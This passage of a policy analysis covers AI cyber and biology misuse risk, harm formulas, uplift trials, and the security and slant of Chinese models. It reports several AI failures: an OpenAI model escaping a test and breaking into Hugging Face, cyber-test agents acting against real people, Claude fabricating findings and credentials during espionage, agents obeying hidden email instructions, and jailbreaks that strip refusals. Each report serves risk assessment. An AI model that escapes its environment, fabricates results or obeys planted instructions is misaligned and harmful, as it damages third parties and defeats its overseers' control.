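Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which is free to use and often depends on volunteers. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic answered the first point in its own report, saying that most of the 90-day periods had not run out, that some patches had gone uncounted, and that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

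Judging by VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), repairs did not rise sharply by autumn, though they should have if the early date had been the main reason there were so few. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws on September 8 and 217 on November 2, while the number of findings rose by almost 12,000. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count from Anthropic of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 reported flaws, which is still only 12%.

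EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009. Most of the others were unchecked candidates, so VulnCheck, which sells security data, makes the repair rate look unfairly low, at 0.6%, by comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. Maintainers can't be blamed for leaving a flaw alone if nobody has told them about it. But if most of the candidates were still waiting for human review when GLM-5.3 came out, defenders didn't use the time well.

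VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful head start would also leave attackers few flaws to exploit, so the figure alone can't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger doesn't cover the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. These patches may be the project's largest benefit, and indirect evidence suggests there are many of them. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when they have a patch for it, so most of these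 flaws had probably been patched.

Not all defenders would have needed a restricted model. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Companies that control their code and pay their engineers could evidently repair it within the window, whereas volunteers with a queue of reports mostly could not. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support gradually from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the patches installed.

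### Costs, waste and early closure

Restricting a model also delays its benefits. Ee and Kraprayoon favour early access for defenders, but they acknowledge that it can hold back lifesaving innovations, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims hard to check. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of virology, where a model that refuses to discuss viruses may hinder a terrorist but also hinders scientists trying to fight disease. A five-month delay for one model with unusual hacking skills seems a small loss. Such a delay would be harder to justify for every new model, especially if defenders had no specific plan for using the time.

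Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about wasted time. They compare an unused buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people had been vaccinated. Hospitals, water utilities and ports are similarly exposed. They were not among the first Glasswing partners, and many lack the staff to use such a model even if they had access. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments choose the most important defenders, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install those tools. One US programme is already spending over $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems. Without such help, a longer buffer would mostly benefit companies that were already coping.

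Theft or copying can cut the preparation time short. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, doesn't require theft. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Zhipu had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond, and the suggestion remains unproven.

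Restricting Mythos Preview probably still provided time to prepare until late August. The best open model that UK AISI tested in July was level with Opus 4.6, which is much weaker than Mythos Preview. This suggests that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had come so close to the frontier by June that the restriction no longer mattered.

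Toner acknowledges that adaptation might not be enough, because several threats might arrive at once or critical infrastructure might prove too hard to overhaul. She adds that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no warning, because attackers would already have the models.

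## From test scores to cyber and biological harm

How urgently defenders should prepare depends on how much damage criminals could do with a model once they have it, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. To estimate this damage, an analyst has to work out how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, and then judge how a model with that score would change each number.

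### Multiplying out the harm

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, has applied this method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model specifies who attacks, whom they attack and broadly how. The expected harm in a year is then

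H = A × T × P × D,

where A is the number of attackers, T is how many attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In its scenario without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. They succeed 6.4% of the time, and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. An attack has several stages, and the 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each one.

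These inputs are rough, since criminals don't publish their failures and security companies' surveys often disagree. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income in their model to cover all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a reported worldwide total of $813 million for 2024.

To estimate the harm AI adds, the analyst recalculates the harm using the value each number would have if attackers had the model, then subtracts the original harm. The difference is the marginal risk in dollars. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, a small increase in each can greatly increase the harm. If a model raised each number by 25%, the harm would be 2.4 times as high (1.25⁴).

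### What experts think a score is worth

Nobody has records that link benchmark scores to criminals' success rates, so SaferAI asks experts. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single stage of an attack, in which a criminal group tries to develop malicious software and install it at a large company. Forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest their AI model could solve.

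They thought the models of the time would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else changed, the total harm with that stronger model would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

The range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malicious software, and that few criminals can use a model well. On the fourth task, the first group's final answers were between 55% and 60%, while one member of the second group initially answered 35%. Both groups had the same information about the model, so a more precise score would not have settled their disagreement.

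The pilot was also very small. After the organisers excluded two people who had misread the question, only five experts' answers remained for the hardest tasks. Another expert lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after a short discussion.

For its nine cyber risk models, SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one model, the ransomware scenario, and the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five invented experts. The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the ransomware scenario, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

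According to these estimates, the best models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in simple email fraud. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decrease partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a quirk in how those experts expressed uncertainty. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

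### Objections to the multiplication

SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. It compares the models to the first systematic estimate of nuclear reactor risk, from 1975. American regulators partly rejected that study in 1979, but it had correctly identified seemingly minor failures as the main source of danger. The accident at Three Mile Island that year began with failures of this kind.

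In the comments on the summary, a critic named Fabien doubts that the comparison holds for cybercrime, because criminals and their victims react to events. If AI makes an attack very profitable, more criminals will try it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been robbed. A formula that multiplies four independent numbers leaves out these effects. Fabien would instead show experts the model and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

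SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, the organisers' formula hides the disagreement. The pilot partly supports him, since its experts couldn't agree even about one stage. But a direct question has a similar weakness, because each expert may imagine a different attack. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and compare the answers.

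*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a pilot survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate the damage from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. When they supposed that AI had made elite attack skills widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

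Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied SaferAI's formula to cybercrime as a whole. They estimated that unrestricted sale of a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to the $500 billion of harm that cybercrime already causes each year. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and the estimate is proportional to the $500 billion figure, which could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as email fraud, where AI probably helps defenders most. If better defences prevented all the added harm from these crimes, about $18 billion a year would remain.

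The harm model includes a multiplier for access, which is 1 when anyone can buy the AI model as an online service. The multiplier is lower when the developer admits only vetted customers, and it can be higher when the parameters are public. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under open sale. An open-weight developer cannot do that after release, so a weaker open model could cause more harm than a stronger closed one, even if its scores are months behind.

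### When a better score changes nothing

A criminal needs more than a capable model. Suppose a gang sends 1,000 false invoices a month, and each company that pays loses $20,000. The gang also needs bank accounts that the police have not yet noticed, and it can find enough of them to receive 25 payments a month. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of persuasive writing | 30% | 60% |
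| Companies willing to pay | 40 | 80 |
| Payments the gang can receive | 25 | 25 |
| Harm in a month | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The score doubles and twice as many companies fall for the fraud, but the harm stays the same because the gang was already short of bank accounts. An analyst who looked only at the writing test would have predicted twice the harm. If the gang later found a way to receive 80 payments, the harm would rise to $1.6 million without any change in the model.

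SaferAI's formula has no such limit on what attackers can handle, but it leaves little room for improvement where they already usually succeed. In the ransomware model, criminals already succeed about 90% of the time at some stages. Even a perfect AI could raise that chance by only about a ninth, however much better it scored on a relevant test.

AI can also shift the bottleneck in an attack. SaferAI estimates that ransomware criminals without AI have more trouble gaining extra privileges on a machine than spreading from there to others, but that with the models of late 2025, spreading is the harder step. Defenders who had only made it harder to gain privileges would have been protecting the wrong step.

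Biological weapons require materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as knowledge. Anterola and colleagues divide the path to an attack into six stages, and information is the main obstacle at only one. They point out that even a great deal of help with information may barely raise the chance of overall success while the physical stages remain so difficult.

That is reassuring about the absolute chance of success, but less so about how much a model could increase it. Suppose a model raises the chance of getting through the information stage from 20% to 80%, and the chance of getting through all the other stages is 0.1%. The chance that an attempt succeeds then quadruples, from 0.02% to 0.08%. A government could ignore such a small chance of a minor harm, but not of a pandemic. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths from each success, the expected toll would rise from 2,000 deaths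 a year to 8,000.

Anterola and colleagues declined to put a number on biological harm because the evidence was too limited. Most tests cover the information stage, and no agreed tests measure how much AI helps with some of the most consequential physical stages.

### What "The Last Ones" measures

For hacking, evaluators can test a whole chain of stages at once. "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, shows why this is better than adding up separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, but neither ever finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten, as UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. The improvement from 11 steps to 16 changed nothing for an attacker who needs the entire network. The next six steps made the attack possible. (A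 thief who only wants some files might be content with step 16.)

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. OpenAI reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that the true rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

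The simulation is easier in some ways than attacking a real company. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could get in. The builders deliberately included weaknesses for it to find. Nobody monitors the network, which lacks the usual defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access.

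A rough calculation shows how much the missing alarms could matter. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would go unnoticed 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a model that finished six attempts in ten without alarms would finish about one in nine. With a 1% chance per step, it would still finish more than four in ten.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested this by adding AI agents that defend the simulated network while another agent attacks it. The defenders strengthen the system, look for intruders and respond to them. The paper reports that attackers succeeded against these defenders between 0% and 55% of the time, depending on the scenario. A smaller model that a company could run on its own machines defended several of the networks as well as a frontier model did, so an attacker with the best model doesn't automatically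 beat a defender with a lesser one.

These defenders were also more attentive than many real ones. In SaferAI's ransomware model, small companies are assumed to keep few records of who opens which files and to rarely check them. A simulation without defenders may be fairly realistic for such companies, but it isn't for a bank with a security team working day and night.

UK AISI has since built harder networks. On December 1, 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Even so, the results remove one reason for dismissing the earlier simulations, because the models found routes that nobody had planted.

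### Intrusions into real networks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up login details, so the operators had to check its work.

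This is one of the few cases in which the numbers of attempts and successes are both roughly known. Most reports describe only an attack that worked, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The case also casts doubt on the idea that a national lead gives protection. The spies were apparently Chinese and used an American model, so their access to it is what mattered.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats that campaign as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking itself. It adds two cases from 2026. In July, during a security test, an OpenAI model found new software flaws, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In August, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and recommends that the United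 States buy more of it, but it did not make up the incidents.

METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in August and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The break-in was not a crime that someone had planned with a model's help. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and discovered that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters.

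These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can act effectively outside a simulation, even against a technology company with a strong incentive to protect itself. They are weaker evidence about the amount of harm. In SaferAI's formula, they show that P is above zero for some well-run targets, but they provide little information about how many criminals would try or how much damage would result. Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, so A and T may be changing too.

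### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Letting volunteers try to make a biological weapon would be irresponsible, so the trials test related but harmless skills. The organisers recruit people with little training, let some of them use language models and give the rest only the internet. They measure uplift as the difference in performance between the two groups.

On written and programming tasks, the uplift is large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The scores were 28% and 5% on a test of practical virology problems, and 41% and 10% on a test about organisms that cause human disease. Novices with models often did as well as experts or better.

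UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models working alone now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed.

The effect in an actual laboratory was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together modelled a longer virology procedure. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the procedure, compared with 6.6% in the group without them.

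A difference of four people against five is too small to show that models made the novices worse. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate but worrying effect. If models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it roughly seven times in ten. The trial is still good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as half the novices succeeding.

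The strong test scores are consistent with the weak laboratory result because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Suppose 60% of novices with the internet can work out what to do, 90% can with a model, and one in ten of those who work it out in either group can then carry it out. A written test would show a large improvement, but the completion rates would be only 6% and 9%. In groups of about 76 people, that is about five successes against seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

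A novice may also fail to notice the mistake that needs explaining. A model excellent at diagnosing failed experiments can't help much if the person describes the wrong symptoms. In a written test, someone else has already described the problem correctly.

The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, so they were nearly a year and a half old by December 2026. The evidence on later models that Anterola and colleagues reviewed in July 2026 consisted mainly of written tests and the companies' own judgements, which are hard to compare. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for helping with such weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as if it had reached a similar threshold. Anthropic kept its extra protections for Opus 4.7 and said its threshold was too vague for it to be confident whether the model had reached it.

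An old trial is less out of date for open-weight models, because they lag behind frontier models. The laboratory results appeared in February 2026. About two months later, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which CAISI found roughly equal to GPT-5 from August 2025. The trial had therefore tested models with about the same general ability, though not necessarily the same laboratory skill, as a model that anyone could soon download. If a trial begins when a frontier model is released and its results come out within eight months, they could be available before an equally capable open model is.

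### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

One reading of this evidence is that test scores overstate how much harm models enable. The novices knew much more with a model but achieved little more in the laboratory. The spies who used Claude failed against most of their targets. Defending agents stopped many simulated attacks, and some stopped all of them. People who take this view expect a similar gap between scores and harm with each new model, since a criminal will still need materials, manual skill or a safe bank account.

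The opposite reading is that attackers already use newer models than the ones these studies describe. SaferAI's cyber estimates were based on models from October 2025, the best of which solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, close to the level the study treated as hypothetical. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Even if the length doubled only every 4.7 months, tasks would have become about eight times as long in the 14 months after SaferAI's study.

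Tests that have become too easy also hide progress. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 barely showed how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones" hid some of the models' ability too, because their performance was still improving when they reached it.

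These readings can both be true, because a test can exaggerate what a model would do in practice and also be a year out of date. An analyst has to correct for both problems, and the corrections differ between cyber and biology.

The argument that practical obstacles keep high test scores from leading to real harm is now much weaker for hacking. Attackers work on computers, where models can do nearly all of the work, and models have now broken into both a better-protected simulation and a real company. It is uncertain how well defenders will use the same models, and that could still make a large difference to the damage.

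In biology, the obstacles are physical, and better answers from a model don't remove them. The laboratory trial therefore deserves more weight than the written tests, even though it is old. But its participants had almost no experience. Someone who has the practical skills and lacks only the knowledge might gain far more from a model, and a trial of novices can't measure that.

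## From use to harm: insecure models, slanted answers and dependence

The last section covered spies and extortionists who used models to harm others. Most people who use a rival country's model don't intend harm, and the warnings they hear are about what the model might do to them. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) wrote to Airbnb, which had said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". They warned that Chinese models pose severe risks, including answers that are manipulative or leave things out. Their November report also warns of insecure behaviour and growing dependence on Chinese suppliers.

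### Hijacking and jailbreaking

An agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by reading her email and sending replies. Suppose an email contains white text on a white background that instructs the agent to forward her passwords. If the agent follows the instruction, the sender has hijacked the agent. CAISI regards hijacking as a growing risk because firms are giving agents more emails, websites and code to read.

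In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, followed planted instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulation. At least some of the DeepSeek rates were also high in absolute terms. In one set of tests, another DeepSeek model, V3.1, produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

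In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. NIST reported that, with one common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The two results involve different victims. A hijacked agent harms the firm that chose it, and the firm can protect itself by choosing a better one. A jailbroken model usually does what its user wants and harms somebody who had no say in the choice. The House Homeland Security Committee says an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from their own offices would not have protected the banks.

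The 94% figure is therefore evidence about misuse, and only limited evidence, because users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, Chinese or American. Resistance to jailbreaks mostly stops people who won't spend the money to do this. According to the House report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), spending about $4,400 cut refusals by Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%.

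CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were much better than DeepSeek's. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries or documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking methods for each type of attack, and none worked. It then ran a program that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

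GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the best public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it helped build attacks when nobody mentioned a bad purpose, as the Chrome tests showed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

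An official who cites the factor of 12 as a fact about Chinese AI in general is therefore describing models from 2025. The comparison also depends on the protection supplied with each model. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI left the American developers' outer filters switched on and gave the Chinese models no added protection, because that is how a firm would receive them. This fairly represents what happens when a firm installs a model without adding filters. A firm can add its own, but CAISI's results don't show how well GLM-5.2 would do with them.

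### What a hijacking rate costs a firm

A firm's expected loss from hijacking in a year is

L = N × a × h × d,

where N is the number of agents, a is how many planted instructions each one meets in a year, h is the share it obeys, and d is the average damage when it obeys. The last number depends mostly on what the agent has access to. In the following example all the figures are invented, except that the Chinese model obeys 12 times as often.

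| Agents | N | a | h | d | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise calls, American model | 500 | 20 | 1% | $1 | $100 |
| Summarise calls, Chinese model | 500 | 20 | 12% | $1 | $1,200 |
| Pay invoices, American model | 20 | 20 | 1% | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay invoices, Chinese model | 20 | 20 | 12% | $50,000 | $2.4 million |
| Pay invoices, Chinese model, clerk stops 95% of false payments | 20 | 20 | 12% | $2,500 | $120,000 |

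Changing the model multiplies the loss by 12 in both jobs, but that means $1,100 for the summaries and $2.2 million for the invoices. The clerk makes more difference than the model, since the firm loses less using the Chinese model with a clerk than the American model without one.

The firm has to weigh this against what it saves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had equal scores on a commercial index. A firm that processes a billion tokens a day would save about $1.3 million a year by using Kimi. That saving makes the Chinese model a good choice for summaries, but not for invoices unless the firm also employs the clerk. List prices can mislead, though. TechRepublic explains that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek lost its price advantage once CAISI counted repeated attempts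 and the use of tools.

The American advantage also shrinks when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, 100 attempts will hijack the American agent in the example 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and the Chinese one almost always. The ratio between their risks falls from 12 for a single attempt to 1.6 for 100, and neither agent is safe enough to have unsupervised control of a firm's bank account.

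Insecure code is a harder problem to deal with by limiting access. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the usual rate were 20%, it would rise to as much as 30%. Running the model on American servers would not help, because the behaviour comes from the model's parameters. It could plausibly be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, rather than sabotage. Few programming requests mention Tibet or Falun Gong, and a firm that checks code for flaws should catch many of the flaws whatever their cause.

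### How slanted the answers are

CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI tested the models on questions chosen for their political sensitivity. DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, the ratio is closer to two than four, and the difference is two or three answers per hundred.

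Language mattered even more for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested at the end of 2025. In Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points, compared with 7% in English and almost none in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so Kimi's 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

Just Security says CAISI has found that the alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in both English and Mandarin. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that description well. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, a model roughly five months older, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in the other languages.

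Self-hosting does not remove a model's slant. A copy running on an American server can still generate denials that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. The slant also extends beyond China's own affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

American chatbots can be slanted too. In May 2025 Elon Musk's Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatment. In one respect a self-hosted Chinese model is safer than a hosted American one, because nobody in China can change the copy a firm runs. The firm can test that copy once on the subjects that matter to its customers, and the results will hold until the firm changes something.

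The size of the problem depends on what people ask. If one conversation in 500 at an American company touches on a subject the party cares about, and the Chinese model gives 2.5 more slanted answers per hundred on such subjects, switching to it adds one slanted answer in every 20,000 conversations. For a history tutor for Chinese-speaking pupils, with half its conversations on such subjects and 9.5 more slanted answers per hundred, switching adds one in about every 21 conversations. A single rule for all users would be too strict for the company or too lax for the tutor.

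### Whether slanted answers change opinions

A slanted answer has a political effect only if it changes what somebody believes or does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to talk to a chatbot about politics.

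Under those conditions chatbots are persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven American models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

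The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of the people in them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

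Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was small but probably real.

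Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely delivered its message, mentioning a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never seen the chatbot mention one, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the group never received the message.

The covert remarks had little effect even on people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate that it was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The remarks were short, typically 54 words against 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

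The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, both models changed people's minds about a basic income when they argued openly, and Claude was more persuasive, so a lack of persuasive ability can't explain the result.

This is good evidence against one fear about Chinese models, that a government could shift public opinion by having a chatbot drop hints into ordinary conversations. The obstacles that Velez and colleagues found don't depend on who gives the instructions. Abortion, immigration and the war in Iran each came up in less than 1% of conversations on their service, and Americans are unlikely to ask about Taiwan more often.

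It is much weaker evidence about the slant that CAISI measured. That slant appears when a user asks about a sensitive subject, so the user always sees it, as in an open conversation. But the answer usually gives information rather than arguing for a position, so the 21 points don't apply either. The slant also comes from training, which can make a model more persuasive than hidden instructions do. And most adults can form their own view of a basic income, but a pupil who has never heard of Tiananmen Square can't notice what an answer leaves out. A survey of opinions would not detect that gap in knowledge, so researchers would have to test what people know after months of using each model.

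Velez and colleagues add that a small effect could still decide a close election. That is true, but only some voters would use the chatbot, so the effect on the whole electorate would be smaller. If a fifth of voters used it and their support moved by 1 point, overall support would move by 0.2 points. A government that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot argue more openly or more often, and outsiders could then detect this by asking the model the same questions every week.

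### Who depends on Chinese models

The House report of November 2026 gives the best account so far of how American firms use these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 families of Chinese models, its threshold for substantial use. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

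The committees fear a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment Congress later paid billions to remove. Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also expects "long-term dependency". *Two Loops* describes two cycles. In one, developers around the world adopt open Chinese models and improve them, which attracts more developers. In the other, Chinese factories use the models and produce data for training better ones. Luong argues that if most developers start from Chinese models, China will shape the design, data formats and security of AI far beyond its borders.

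Heavy use of a model creates dependence only when the user has no alternative within reach. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. This is the company's own estimate, and it had reason to reassure the investigators. Still, it suggests that dependence is confined to a few deeply embedded models.

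### What a supplier can still do

The leverage of a Chinese developer, or of the government behind it, varies with what the customer relies on.

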